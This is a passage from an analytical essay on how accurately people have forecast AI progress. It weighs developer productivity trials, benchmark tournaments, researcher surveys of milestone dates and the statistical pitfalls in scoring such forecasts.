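If METR is right, the forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong for the first half of 2025 but could be about right for the end of the year. The developers may have been months early, which matters less to someone planning several years ahead than to someone deciding whether to buy the tools now.

### Why tests, sales and work move at different speeds

A benchmark record is the best result any system has achieved on tasks chosen because they are easy to score. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems are clean, give quick feedback and rarely require juggling several jobs, unlike research at an AI company with millions of lines of code. Such tests also leave out the work of checking and fixing what the AI produces. The programmers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking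 and cleaning up its work. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, but it tended to omit documentation, some tests or the required formatting. An automatic test would pass many of those attempts, but the project's maintainers would reject them.

Even a reliable tool improves only the part of the job it is used for. If AI halves the time a developer spends writing code, and writing code fills 40% of the week, the week's work takes 80% as long, or more if checking the AI's output takes time. Making the tool twice as fast again raises the saving only from 20% to 30%. Similarly, much of a novice's difficulty in a laboratory may come from lacking skills that nobody writes down, and better answers to written questions do little to teach those skills.

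Sales of AI tools depend on how many people buy them and how much buyers expect from them, and neither has to match the tools' measured effect. The developers in the first trial were slower with AI, yet they thought it had helped, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. By late 2025, some developers would not give up AI for $50 an hour. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers that figure weak evidence, partly because it relied on an AI model's estimates of respondents' pay. Still, if companies buy tools because their staff want them, revenue can multiply before anyone has measured a gain in productivity.

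Epoch AI's analyst suggested the opposite reading, that revenue shows AI becoming useful faster than even people who expect rapid progress had predicted. The trials do not refute this, because they cover programmers on familiar projects and novices in a laboratory, and most customers are neither. Customers who get nothing from a subscription can also cancel it. Which reading is right depends on whether customers can judge what they are getting. The programmers in METR's first trial could not judge this accurately, at least on average, and they used the tools for dozens of hours.

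Usefulness is also hard to define. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people take on less important work when AI makes it quick. A researcher might have AI build an interactive data display that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. A forecaster who predicts a threefold speed-up and one who predicts a 1.5-fold gain in value may therefore expect the same future.

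Self-reports are also weak evidence of whether such a forecast was right. The survey's respondents were about 2% of the people METR emailed, plus others from its own networks. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown that spring in a different group. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures, and concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect had both overstated their gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to judge how long tasks would have taken without AI, and estimated that seven of METR's technical staff had worked between 1.5 and 13 times faster on them. Its author regards those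 figures as a rough upper limit and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. The survey's respondents expect AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and whether that turns out too low or too high may depend on which of these methods is used to check it.

### What this means for a single overall lean

When Prieto pooled his questions, errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The outcome percentiles averaged 0.63 on benchmarks, where forecasts tended to be too slow, and about 0.27 on everything else, where they tended to be too fast. Benchmarks made up 46% of the questions. If they had made up about 64%, the same forecasters with the same errors would have produced an average of 0.5, and their forecasts would have seemed to have no lean. A higher share would have made the forecasts look too slow overall, and a lower one too fast. The choice of questions therefore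 strongly affects the result, and organisers like benchmarks because the answers are easy to look up.

The two trials also differ from the other cases because the experts had to predict how much existing tools would help a particular group of people, whereas someone forecasting a benchmark a year ahead has to predict how fast AI will improve. The experts overestimated the help, so their forecasts count as too fast, but we can learn little from their error about the speed of progress. A person can overrate how much today's models help a novice in a laboratory and still underrate how much better next year's models will be. The virology survey and the laboratory trial suggest that biologists as a group did something close to this, though the two sets of forecasts came from mostly different people.

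The mix of subjects also affects which forecasters look accurate. On the XPT's AI questions, superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did, which made them less accurate. They again expected less in Parry and colleagues' survey, but there they were the most accurate group. Someone who always expects a little less of AI than the specialists do will score well on laboratory trials and badly on benchmarks, even if they know no more than the specialists about either.

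## Do forecasts go further wrong the further ahead they look?

Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted the FrontierMath record a year ahead to within a point. In 2026, AI systems passed the level that the LEAP panel had forecast for the end of 2030. Whether forecasts get worse the further ahead they look depends partly on how we measure error, though comparisons like this suggest that they do.

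### One mistake in three units

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months while a forecaster assumes seven. METR's time horizon has grown at roughly these two rates, the faster one recently and the slower one on average since 2019. After t months, the forecast is too low by a factor of

2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/7) = 2^(3t/28)

which is about 2.4 after one year and 14.5 after three. The table follows this forecaster for five years. The last three columns apply the same two rates to a benchmark score that starts at 5%. Here the quantity that doubles is the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one failed, so the score follows an S-shaped curve and never passes 100%.

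| Forecast horizon | Forecast too low by a factor of | Forecast level arrives early by | Actual test score | Forecast test score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 5 months | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| 2 years | 5.9 | 10 months | 77% | 36% | 41 |
| 3 years | 14.5 | 15 months | 96% | 65% | 31 |
| 4 years | 35 | 21 months | 99.5% | 86% | 14 |
| 5 years | 86 | 26 months | 99.9% | 95% | 5 |

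The forecaster's only mistake, in every row, is the growth rate. Measured as a multiple, the error grows faster and faster. In months it grows steadily, and as a share of the forecast horizon it stays constant, because every level arrives in four-sevenths of the time the forecaster allowed. In percentage points it grows for two years and then shrinks, because the real score nears its maximum and the forecast catches up, so the five-year forecast looks accurate if checked alone.

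Measuring errors in percentage points can also mislead at the bottom of the scale. Todd says some of his forecasts were too slow because he hadn't appreciated that, under steady exponential progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecast of 2% for a benchmark that reaches 4% is only two points off but misses a whole doubling.

### Errors one to three years ahead

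| Forecasts | Forecast horizon | Forecasters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, scored by Prieto | 4 months to 2 years | Metaculus users | No detectable change in accuracy with horizon |
| Hypermind contest, MATH benchmark | About 10 and 22 months | 60 to 70 paid forecasters | 38 points too low, then 49 points too low |
| AI Digest survey, five benchmarks | 11 to 13 months | 421 volunteers, mostly close followers of AI | Two almost exact, one 7 points too high, two too low by 13 and 20 points |
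| XPT, four AI questions | About 2 to 3 years | Superforecasters and experts | Outcomes at the 75th percentile of experts' forecasts and the 90th of superforecasters', on average |

Errors in the table seem to grow as forecasts look further ahead, but any of several differences between the rows could produce this pattern even if the forecast horizon had no effect. The rows use three different measures and cover different forecasters, questions and years. The XPT closed before ChatGPT came out, most AI Digest respondents had already seen o3's scores, and Prieto's questions included subjects on which forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

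The Hypermind contest is the closest to a fair test, because the same people forecast the same benchmark at several distances on the same day. Converted to odds, their MATH forecast was too low by a factor of about 7 after ten months and about 8.6 after 22 months. If they had assumed too slow a rate, as in the worked example, the second factor would have been about 70. They missed one large jump, Minerva's in June 2022, and most of the error at 22 months was carried over from it. By contrast, the longest-range forecasts on Prieto's benchmark questions were not consistently too high or too low, although several of the records involved had stopped rising.

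The LEAP panel's answers about METR's time horizon allow a similar comparison, although the later dates have not arrived. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median date for eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes only one and a quarter doublings, so the two answers together imply that each doubling after 2026 will take nearly three years. For superforecasters, who gave 2028, the figure is about 15 months. Medians from two questions need not describe any one person's view, and progress may slow down. But if progress continues at even half its recent pace, the experts' 2030 date will be much less accurate than their forecast for 2026.

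### The milestones of 2016

Surveys of AI researchers cover a much longer period than any tournament. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. The milestones included folding laundry and proving new theorems, and the median forecasts ranged from 2019 to 2066.

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the list nearly seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and at first judged it "just right". He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had been 90% sure it would have by then.

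The count is rough. Alexander's table has eight late milestones, five overdue and three that arrived up to a year late. He also marks two of his six early arrivals, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from video, as unachieved in a later table of the same essay. Depending on how these are counted, the ratio of early to late milestones ranges from six against six to four against eight, and there are too few milestones for either to be good evidence that they tend to arrive early or late.

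The count also suffers from the selection effect that Dillon found in Metaculus' date questions, as grouping the milestones by forecast date shows.

| Median date forecast in 2016 | Milestones | Reached when Alexander graded them |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 9 | 4 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 0 |

All six milestones that arrived early had been forecast for 2026, and none of the 15 forecast for that year could yet have been late. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance is the same every year, it has a bit more than a one in three chance of arriving within the first six and a half. We would therefore expect five or six of the 15 to have arrived by then, and six had. Fewer than half of the nine milestones due by 2022 had arrived, so the shorter forecasts were if anything slightly too early. On this evidence the researchers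 did no worse at ten years than at five. The 15 have now come due, but nobody appears to have published a grading of them since.

Alexander withdrew his praise later in the same essay because of a second survey, which Grace ran in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and nearly all new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. For example, an AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected that milestone in 2027.

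People may distrust a question about something that has already been done, so Alexander looked for milestones that had not been reached when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out three months later, and his judges ruled that it met five of them. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. The order in which the researchers expected milestones to be reached was also almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

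Alexander's explanation is that researchers mostly reported how hard a task felt. In both 2016 and 2022, he argues, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten and hard ones about 50. If AI learned a middling task in 2022, a forecast of six years would look accurate if made in 2016 and wrong if made in 2022. Nearly half of the 2016 medians fell exactly ten years out, which fits this explanation. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later.

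A forecast date can slip even when the forecasters were careful. If a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, six years without it should push the median date back by six years. But this reasoning doesn't apply to milestones that AI had already reached, which are the strongest evidence against the 2022 answers. Those answers were also far off on tasks that were only months away, so a long forecast horizon does not explain the errors.

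### Forecasts of mathematics and the results of 2026

The researchers' long-range dates have failed most clearly in mathematics. In 2016, their median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. By 2022, it had moved to 2037.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers on when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. Each person answered for four tasks, so each date rests on about 250 answers. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Researchers expected only six tasks to be more than ten years away, including installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years), writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19), proving publishable theorems (22), and solving a long-standing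 problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem (27, or about 2050).

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its list. By Todd's account, the median date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2054. That was about four years later than the previous forecast, although such a problem was solved less than two years after the new survey.

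On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, after thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused the company of copying an approach that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent months developing, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Todd wrote in late October that nobody had yet formally validated the solution. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on the same problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

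That same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks, and said Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

The checking has been unusually thorough. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified a day later that both the statement and the proof were correct. They ran several independent checking programs on a separate export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the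 checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written its core checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

Human acceptance will take longer. Alpöge admits that he does not understand every argument in the proof. Before the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a prize, it requires general acceptance by mathematicians as well as the two-year wait after publication. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that it had not decided whether to make an award. Any forecasting question that depends on the prize therefore cannot resolve yes on this proof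 before late 2028.

Each problem leaves a different doubt about whether the researchers' milestone has been met. Computers have checked the Riemann proof in full, but a mathematician steered the work, so a strict reader could say that AI did not solve the problem alone. OpenAI's agents seem to have needed less steering, but their solution was less well confirmed when Todd wrote. Many mathematicians are no longer waiting for these doubts to be settled. A draft plan for Dutch mathematics in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) treats both problems as resolved with substantial help from AI.

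Researchers asked in 2023 expected a wait of 27 years, and if we accept September 2026 as the date, the actual wait was about three. Those asked in December 2024 expected about 29 years, and it took less than two. The forecast made closer to the event was worse, both in years and as a proportion of the expected wait. The survey's wording makes the errors slightly bigger, because a task counted as "feasible" once a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. This one may therefore have been feasible by September 2025.

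This is one of 39 milestones, and it attracts attention because the forecast missed by so much. The researchers' dates for wiring a house or folding laundry could still prove too early. The 2054 figure is also a median, and some respondents will have given much earlier dates.

### Dates that have been revised but not resolved

The forecasts people quote most often are for AI that matches humans at everything, and none of them has resolved. In all four surveys, researchers gave two such forecasts, one for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and one for when they will be able to do the same for every occupation.

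| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of AI doing every task | Even chance of AI doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The fall from 2061 to 2042 is a disagreement between two groups of researchers, either of which could be wrong, so it doesn't show that the 2016 forecast was off by 19 years. A forecast can be checked only once the event happens or the forecast year passes without it. Until then, a change in the date means only that opinions have changed.

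The dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities put an even chance of AI doing every task 17 years away. Those who gave a probability for each of three fixed years put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023. The result also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgment. This is probably why the 2016 researchers' date for an AI-written bestseller is 2046 in Alexander's table and 2059 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022).

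Zhang and colleagues also compared answers from the same people, so that a change in respondents could not explain a shift in dates. They matched the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 people, whose combined date for AI doing every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but it went in the opposite direction to the later surveys. Among the new respondents, the date for AI writing a bestseller had moved 25 years earlier, to 2034. Dates for single tasks have also moved in both directions. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues find that, of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier. But between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 dates moved earlier.

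Metaculus has two long-running questions on when general AI will arrive, with thousands of forecasts between them. The easier one requires a system that can, among other things, pass a college entrance exam and play video games. The harder one also requires the system to answer expert-level questions on any subject and assemble a Lego set. The median forecast date for each question shifts as people react to new models, and commentators often cite the shifts as proof that earlier forecasts were too late. Nobody can score those forecasts until a system meets the criteria or enough of the forecast dates have passed.

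A forecaster who expects her date to be earlier next year should move it now, so a long run of revisions toward earlier dates would suggest a bias toward dates that are too late. The surveys do not yet show such a run. The forecast date for AI doing every task barely moved in the six years to 2022, and most of the shift to earlier dates since then came in the single year when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

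The forecasts for the nearest dates in these surveys will be easier to check. In 2023, researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's own. They also gave a 10% chance that AI could do every human task by 2027. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the outcome will be consistent with almost any forecast, including theirs.

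## How much can so few scored questions prove?

The case that forecasters expect too little AI progress rests mostly on a few benchmark results. Two of the scorings did not separate questions about what AI systems can do from other questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) sorted its 64 questions by the form of the answer, and the 152 questions that Metaculus scored in 2023 mixed capabilities with funding, legislation and company strategy. The table covers the four scorings in which capability questions can be counted. It leaves out questions on computing power, revenue, publications and public opinion, and its last column counts each benchmark or contest once, even if the organisers asked about several dates.

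| Scoring | Questions scored | About AI capabilities | Different tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, 2023 | 69 | 32 | 13 |
| Hypermind contest, 2022 and 2023 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| XPT, 2025 | 38 | 4 | 4 |
| AI Digest survey, 2026 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The 47 capability results come from at most 24 tests, because MATH and MMLU appear in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT. Those two benchmarks supply six of the ten results in the contest and XPT rows. (The AI Digest survey's three resolved questions about OpenAI's risk ratings also concern capabilities, but OpenAI itself decided the answers.) Prieto noted that his Metaculus analysis partly overlapped with the earlier ones, so adding their questions together would count some twice.

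### How many questions it takes to detect a lean

A forecasting question produces one outcome, which is weak evidence of whether the probability was right. Bosse and colleagues give the example of distinguishing a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. By the usual statistical standards, a scorer would need about 180 independent yes-or-no questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

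Outcome percentiles carry more information. If forecasts are calibrated, the percentiles have a standard deviation of 0.29, so their average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.29/√n. The same 80% chance of detecting an average of 0.63, which Prieto found on benchmarks, would require about 39 independent questions. Detecting an average of 0.75 would require about 11.

Prieto had 32 benchmark questions, and they were not independent. For example, Metaculus asked about performance on COCO, an object-detection test, for more than one date. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), the community predicted 62.8 for February 2023 and the result was 65.4. The forecast for June 2021 was also too low. If forecasters in early 2021 underestimated how fast object detection was improving, that one mistake would produce both errors.

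If we treat each of the 13 benchmarks as one observation and keep the same average and spread, the 95% interval for Prieto's benchmark average widens from 0.52–0.74 to about 0.45–0.81, which includes 0.5. This correction is too harsh, because a second question about the same benchmark adds some information. But the interval would reach 0.5 even if percentiles for the same benchmark had a correlation of only about 0.25.

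### Four XPT results, or one

The XPT seems to offer much stronger evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that superforecasters gave to the four AI results, and multiplying them gives

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. The experts' probabilities multiply to about 0.002, or 1 in 500. These numbers suggest that both groups were badly wrong and that the superforecasters were about 65 times worse.

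Both conclusions are mistaken. The product of four probabilities is small even for a perfect forecaster. For a calibrated forecaster, each of these figures is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the typical product of four is about 1 in 40. A calibrated forecaster would get a product of 1 in 500 or lower about 13% of the time.

The other problem is that multiplication assumes the four results were unrelated, when better language models drove all of them. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would miss on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related problem with questions about US politics in 2025, as seen from 2023. So many of the answers depend on the presidential election that a benchmark of such questions can reward gambling over honest uncertainty.

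A simple calculation allows for both problems. First convert each probability into a bell-curve score z, the number of standard deviations above the middle at which a result that unlikely would fall. The superforecasters' four probabilities become 1.32, 1.46, 0.84 and 2.00, which add up to 5.62. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the combined score is

z = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) ÷ √(4 + 12ρ)

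because the variance of the sum is made up of four variances of 1 and twelve covariances of ρ. The table shows how often a calibrated group would do at least this badly in the same direction.

| Correlation between results | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four separate surprises) | 0.25% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 21% |
| 1 (one surprise) | 8% | 23% |

If the correlation between the four results is 0.5, they contain about as much information as 1.6 independent results. If it is 0.8, they contain about as much as 1.2. Four results are too few to measure the correlation, but a high value is plausible. In a different set of tests, Epoch AI found that models that score higher on coding also tend to score higher on mathematics and computer use, perhaps because all three reflect the same underlying ability.

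The selection effect in the Olympiad question makes the figures look worse for the forecasters than they should. Without it, the superforecasters' figure is between 2% and 11% and the experts' is between 17% and 29%, depending on the correlation. So the superforecasters' errors are moderately good evidence that their forecasts were too slow, but the experts' errors could easily be bad luck.

### How the choice of questions affects the answer

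People who write forecasting questions want the answers to be uncertain, so they usually choose benchmarks that researchers are still working on and no system has come close to solving. When AI Digest opened its survey, the best scores on its four percentage-based benchmarks ranged from 2% to 55%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A one-year question about a new benchmark will therefore often cover the period when scores climb fastest.

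This would not produce a lean if forecasters allowed for it. But it limits what we can conclude from the lean, since forecasts may be too slow on new tests but accurate or too fast on old ones. Prieto's last group of benchmark questions, which included several stalled records, showed no lean.

Most of these questions are also about the best score by any system, which almost never falls, so a forecast close to the current record can be far too low but not far too high. A higher forecast, such as 90% for January 2022 on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, could have been wrong in either direction. Prieto's data give a median forecast of 86.9% for that question, with the middle half of the distribution between 86.5% and 87.6%. The result was 88.3%, only 1.4 points above the median but at the 98th percentile of the distribution.

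Late testing also pushes results up, because finding an overlooked result can only raise the record for a past date. Forecasts graded soon after the deadline will therefore tend to look more aggressive than they would a year later. Epoch AI's revision of the OSWorld result, for example, doubled the AI Digest survey's error on that question.

Other features of the questions lower the recorded results, which makes forecasts of progress look too fast. Dillon found that some records had risen less than expected because nobody seemed to have tried to beat them. In another case, researchers had apparently met a question's technical requirements but not its requirement to submit the work to a journal. Companies may also withhold results, although the survey respondents who expected this on Cybench were wrong. Faulty test items can also limit scores. Epoch AI doubted that they had capped SWE-bench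 Verified scores at about 80%, but OpenAI's later audit found more faulty problems than Epoch AI had assumed.

It is hard to say which set of effects is stronger overall. For the AI Digest survey, they mostly strengthen the impression that forecasts were too slow, since the OSWorld gap grew and the one forecast that was clearly too fast was for a benchmark with faulty tests. Even so, although four of the five benchmark forecasts were too slow, at least four would be too slow 19% of the time if each error were equally likely to go either way, and two of the four errors were tiny.

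### When the scorer takes the forecast

Prieto scored forecasts as they stood when each question closed, Dillon scored them as they stood a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, and Metaculus averaged over that whole time. Suppose a record rises by two points a month for a year, from 40% to 64%, and a forecaster always expects it to rise by one point a month from its current level. Her bias is the same all year, but her measured error depends on which date's forecast is scored and on when the question closes.

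| Moment of scoring | Error if the question closes after 12 months | Error if it closes after 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 9 points | 11.5 points |
| Average over the question's life | 6 points | 11 points |
| At close | 0 points | 10 points |

Scoring a question when it closes hides the lean completely if the question stays open until the answer is known, but when it is scored barely matters if it closes long before then. Most of Prieto's questions closed early. The COCO question for February 2023, for example, opened on 14 February 2021 and closed two months later, so all three methods would have used forecasts made at least 22 months before the result. His choice of when to score therefore probably did not hide much of the lean, though it did make the forecasts look less accurate than Metaculus forecasts usually do, as Muehlbacher complained.

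Outcome percentiles are less affected by this problem than errors in points, provided forecasters narrow their ranges as the date approaches. If the forecaster in the example spreads her probability evenly over 12 points either side of her median with a year to go, and over three points either side with three months to go, the outcome falls at the top edge of her range both times. Her percentile is 1 whenever it is scored before the answer is known.

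The time of scoring matters more for Dillon's binary questions, which had a median length of only 77 days. If he had scored them at close, many of the forecasts would already have been near 0% or 100%, and most of the gap between the expected and actual numbers of developments would probably have disappeared. The drawback of scoring early is that fewer people have made a forecast by then. On the part of Metaculus reserved for AI questions, the median question had only 12 predictions a quarter of the way through, compared with 39 for the others.

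Averaging scores over time avoids having to choose one moment to score, but it gives the most weight to whichever forecast stood longest. If someone forecasts when a question opens and again a day later, and the question closes two days after that, the second forecast counts twice as much as the first. By Grilo's figures for all Metaculus questions, the community's Brier score was more than a third worse when averaged over time than at resolution.

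### Overconfidence as a rival explanation

Some of the apparent lean could be overconfidence. Ranges that are too narrow miss on both sides in the long run, but with few questions most of the misses may fall on one side by chance. Four unrelated misses would all go the same way one time in eight. If the four have a common cause, they will go the same way nearly every time, so one overconfident guess about language models in 2022 could have produced the whole XPT pattern.

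Dillon's numeric questions fit this explanation well. All but two outcomes fell outside the middle half of the forecast, with progress faster than that range in eight cases and slower in six. Prieto's forecasts of too much progress also fit it, since extreme misses among them were twice as common as they should have been. He did not think any of the biggest misses in the tournament were near misses.

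But overconfidence alone doesn't explain why Prieto's misses differ by subject. If the ranges were simply too narrow, each subject would have surprises in both directions. On benchmarks, 15 of 32 outcomes fell above the forecast's upper quartile, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. On the other subjects, none of the 37 outcomes did, compared with an expected nine or so. That result is less striking than it would be for 37 unrelated questions, because some outcomes shared causes such as high chip prices and the fall in technology shares, but those causes don't explain the publication counts.

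The machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before any answer was known (*AI forecasting retrospective*, 2025). In late 2024 he asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. Each forecast was to be a 90% interval, a range that should contain the answer nine times in ten. One question was what share of entrants in a major programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would outperform.

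Carlini plotted the answers and found that no single outcome fell within more than half of the intervals. Whatever happens in 2027, at least half of the respondents will be wrong on that question, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving "0% to 100%". He reports the same overconfidence on every question, and he saw it both among people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and among those who think language models will never be useful.

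The test is clever because it works without outcomes. If respondents' 90% intervals were calibrated on average, about 90% of them would contain the answer, which is impossible when no possible answer falls inside more than half of them. The test can't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, because that depends on the outcome. The respondents were also readers of Carlini's website who chose to take part, and he had not graded their answers when he wrote.

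Forecasters did better in the AI Digest survey, where their ranges were on average about as wide as they should have been. But those forecasts looked only a year ahead, while Carlini's looked two to five. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

Overconfident people can produce a reasonable combined forecast if they disagree enough. If half of them are sure a score will be 30 to 40% and the other half are sure it will be 70 to 80%, the pooled distribution is wide even though every individual range is narrow. Carlini's finding about individual forecasters therefore does not show that the aggregates in the other scorings were overconfident.

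### What is left of each scoring

Dillon's evidence of overconfidence on numeric questions holds up, since only two of 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast range, which is hard to attribute to luck unless the questions were closely related. His evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon is weaker. They expected 43% of the binary developments to happen, and 27% did. But Bosse and colleagues found that about 30% of all binary questions on Metaculus resolve yes, so the AI questions did so about as often as others. The error could reflect a general tendency to overestimate the probability of unlikely events that is not specific to AI. Dillon's earlier work on questions with longer horizons had found something similar.

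Metaculus' 2023 analysis still supports the claim that its continuous forecasts beat an even spread of probability. It has no bearing on the lean.

Prieto's evidence that forecasts differed by subject is stronger than his evidence that benchmark forecasts were too slow. He compared the categories in a regression, and benchmarks differed from each of the other three with a p-value below 0.01. The interval for benchmarks does not overlap with those for publications or computing power, and it overlaps slightly with the one for economic indicators. Repeated questions weaken these comparisons too, but the gaps between categories are much larger to begin with. Benchmark forecasts in 2021 were therefore probably slower, relative to what happened, than forecasts on other subjects, though they may not have been much too slow in absolute terms.

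In the Hypermind contest, most of the error on MATH came from a single event, Minerva's release in June 2022. The platform's limit on how wide a forecast could be may have turned the first miss on MMLU from a moderate one into an extreme one. The second miss on MMLU, in 2023, is better evidence, because the forecasters had already seen the record exceed their forecast once. But both misses came from the same paid volunteers on the same benchmark, so they show a persistent fault in only one group.

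In the XPT, the superforecasters' lean still counts as one moderately surprising result, but the experts' lean does not count as a statistical finding. Although the experts gave all four outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, these should not be counted as four wins for expertise, because a group that expected more of language models would give higher probabilities to all four.

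The AI Digest survey gives little evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress on benchmarks. Its revenue forecast was far off, but that was one question about three companies that grew together, and an outdated starting figure caused part of the error. In the grading of the *AI 2027* scenario, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the scenario is also a single fast path, so this result can't offset or confirm a bias among forecasters generally.

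The LEAP panel's overtaken forecasts are the hardest to weigh, because forecasts that are too slow can be proved wrong early, while those that are too fast can't be proved wrong until their dates arrive. Still, AI passed the panel's end-of-2030 median for LiveCodeBench Pro within weeks, on a test of 15 problems, and got most of the way to its 2030 median for FrontierMath in little more than a year. These timing errors are large enough to count against the two forecasts on their own, but estimating how often the panel makes such errors would take many more questions.

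## Why do forecasters miss AI progress, and do they correct for it?

Most of the misses that hold up under scrutiny underestimated how fast language models would improve. Forecasters and scorers have suggested several causes, which can be checked against the outcomes and forecasters' written reasons. The written reasons are limited evidence, because only a few dozen of AI Digest's 421 respondents explained their benchmark forecasts, and someone's stated reason may not be what produced the number. Murphy and colleagues analysed far more text, 1.7 million words from the LEAP panel, to describe the thinking behind forecasts of fast and slow progress, but they did so before most of the outcomes were known.

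### Old trends and old figures

Epoch AI's analyst thought some Cybench respondents had ignored the trend altogether, and could not tell how these respondents had turned their remarks about hard tasks into a number. On RE-Bench, where the outcome was 1.13, most people who forecast less than 0.9 gave no substantial reason, and some called their answers naive guesses.

The median expert on the LEAP panel expected METR's time horizon to grow at about its average pace since 2019, so ignoring the trend doesn't explain the panel's forecast. The panellists either used this older, slower trend or expected the faster one since 2024 to fade.

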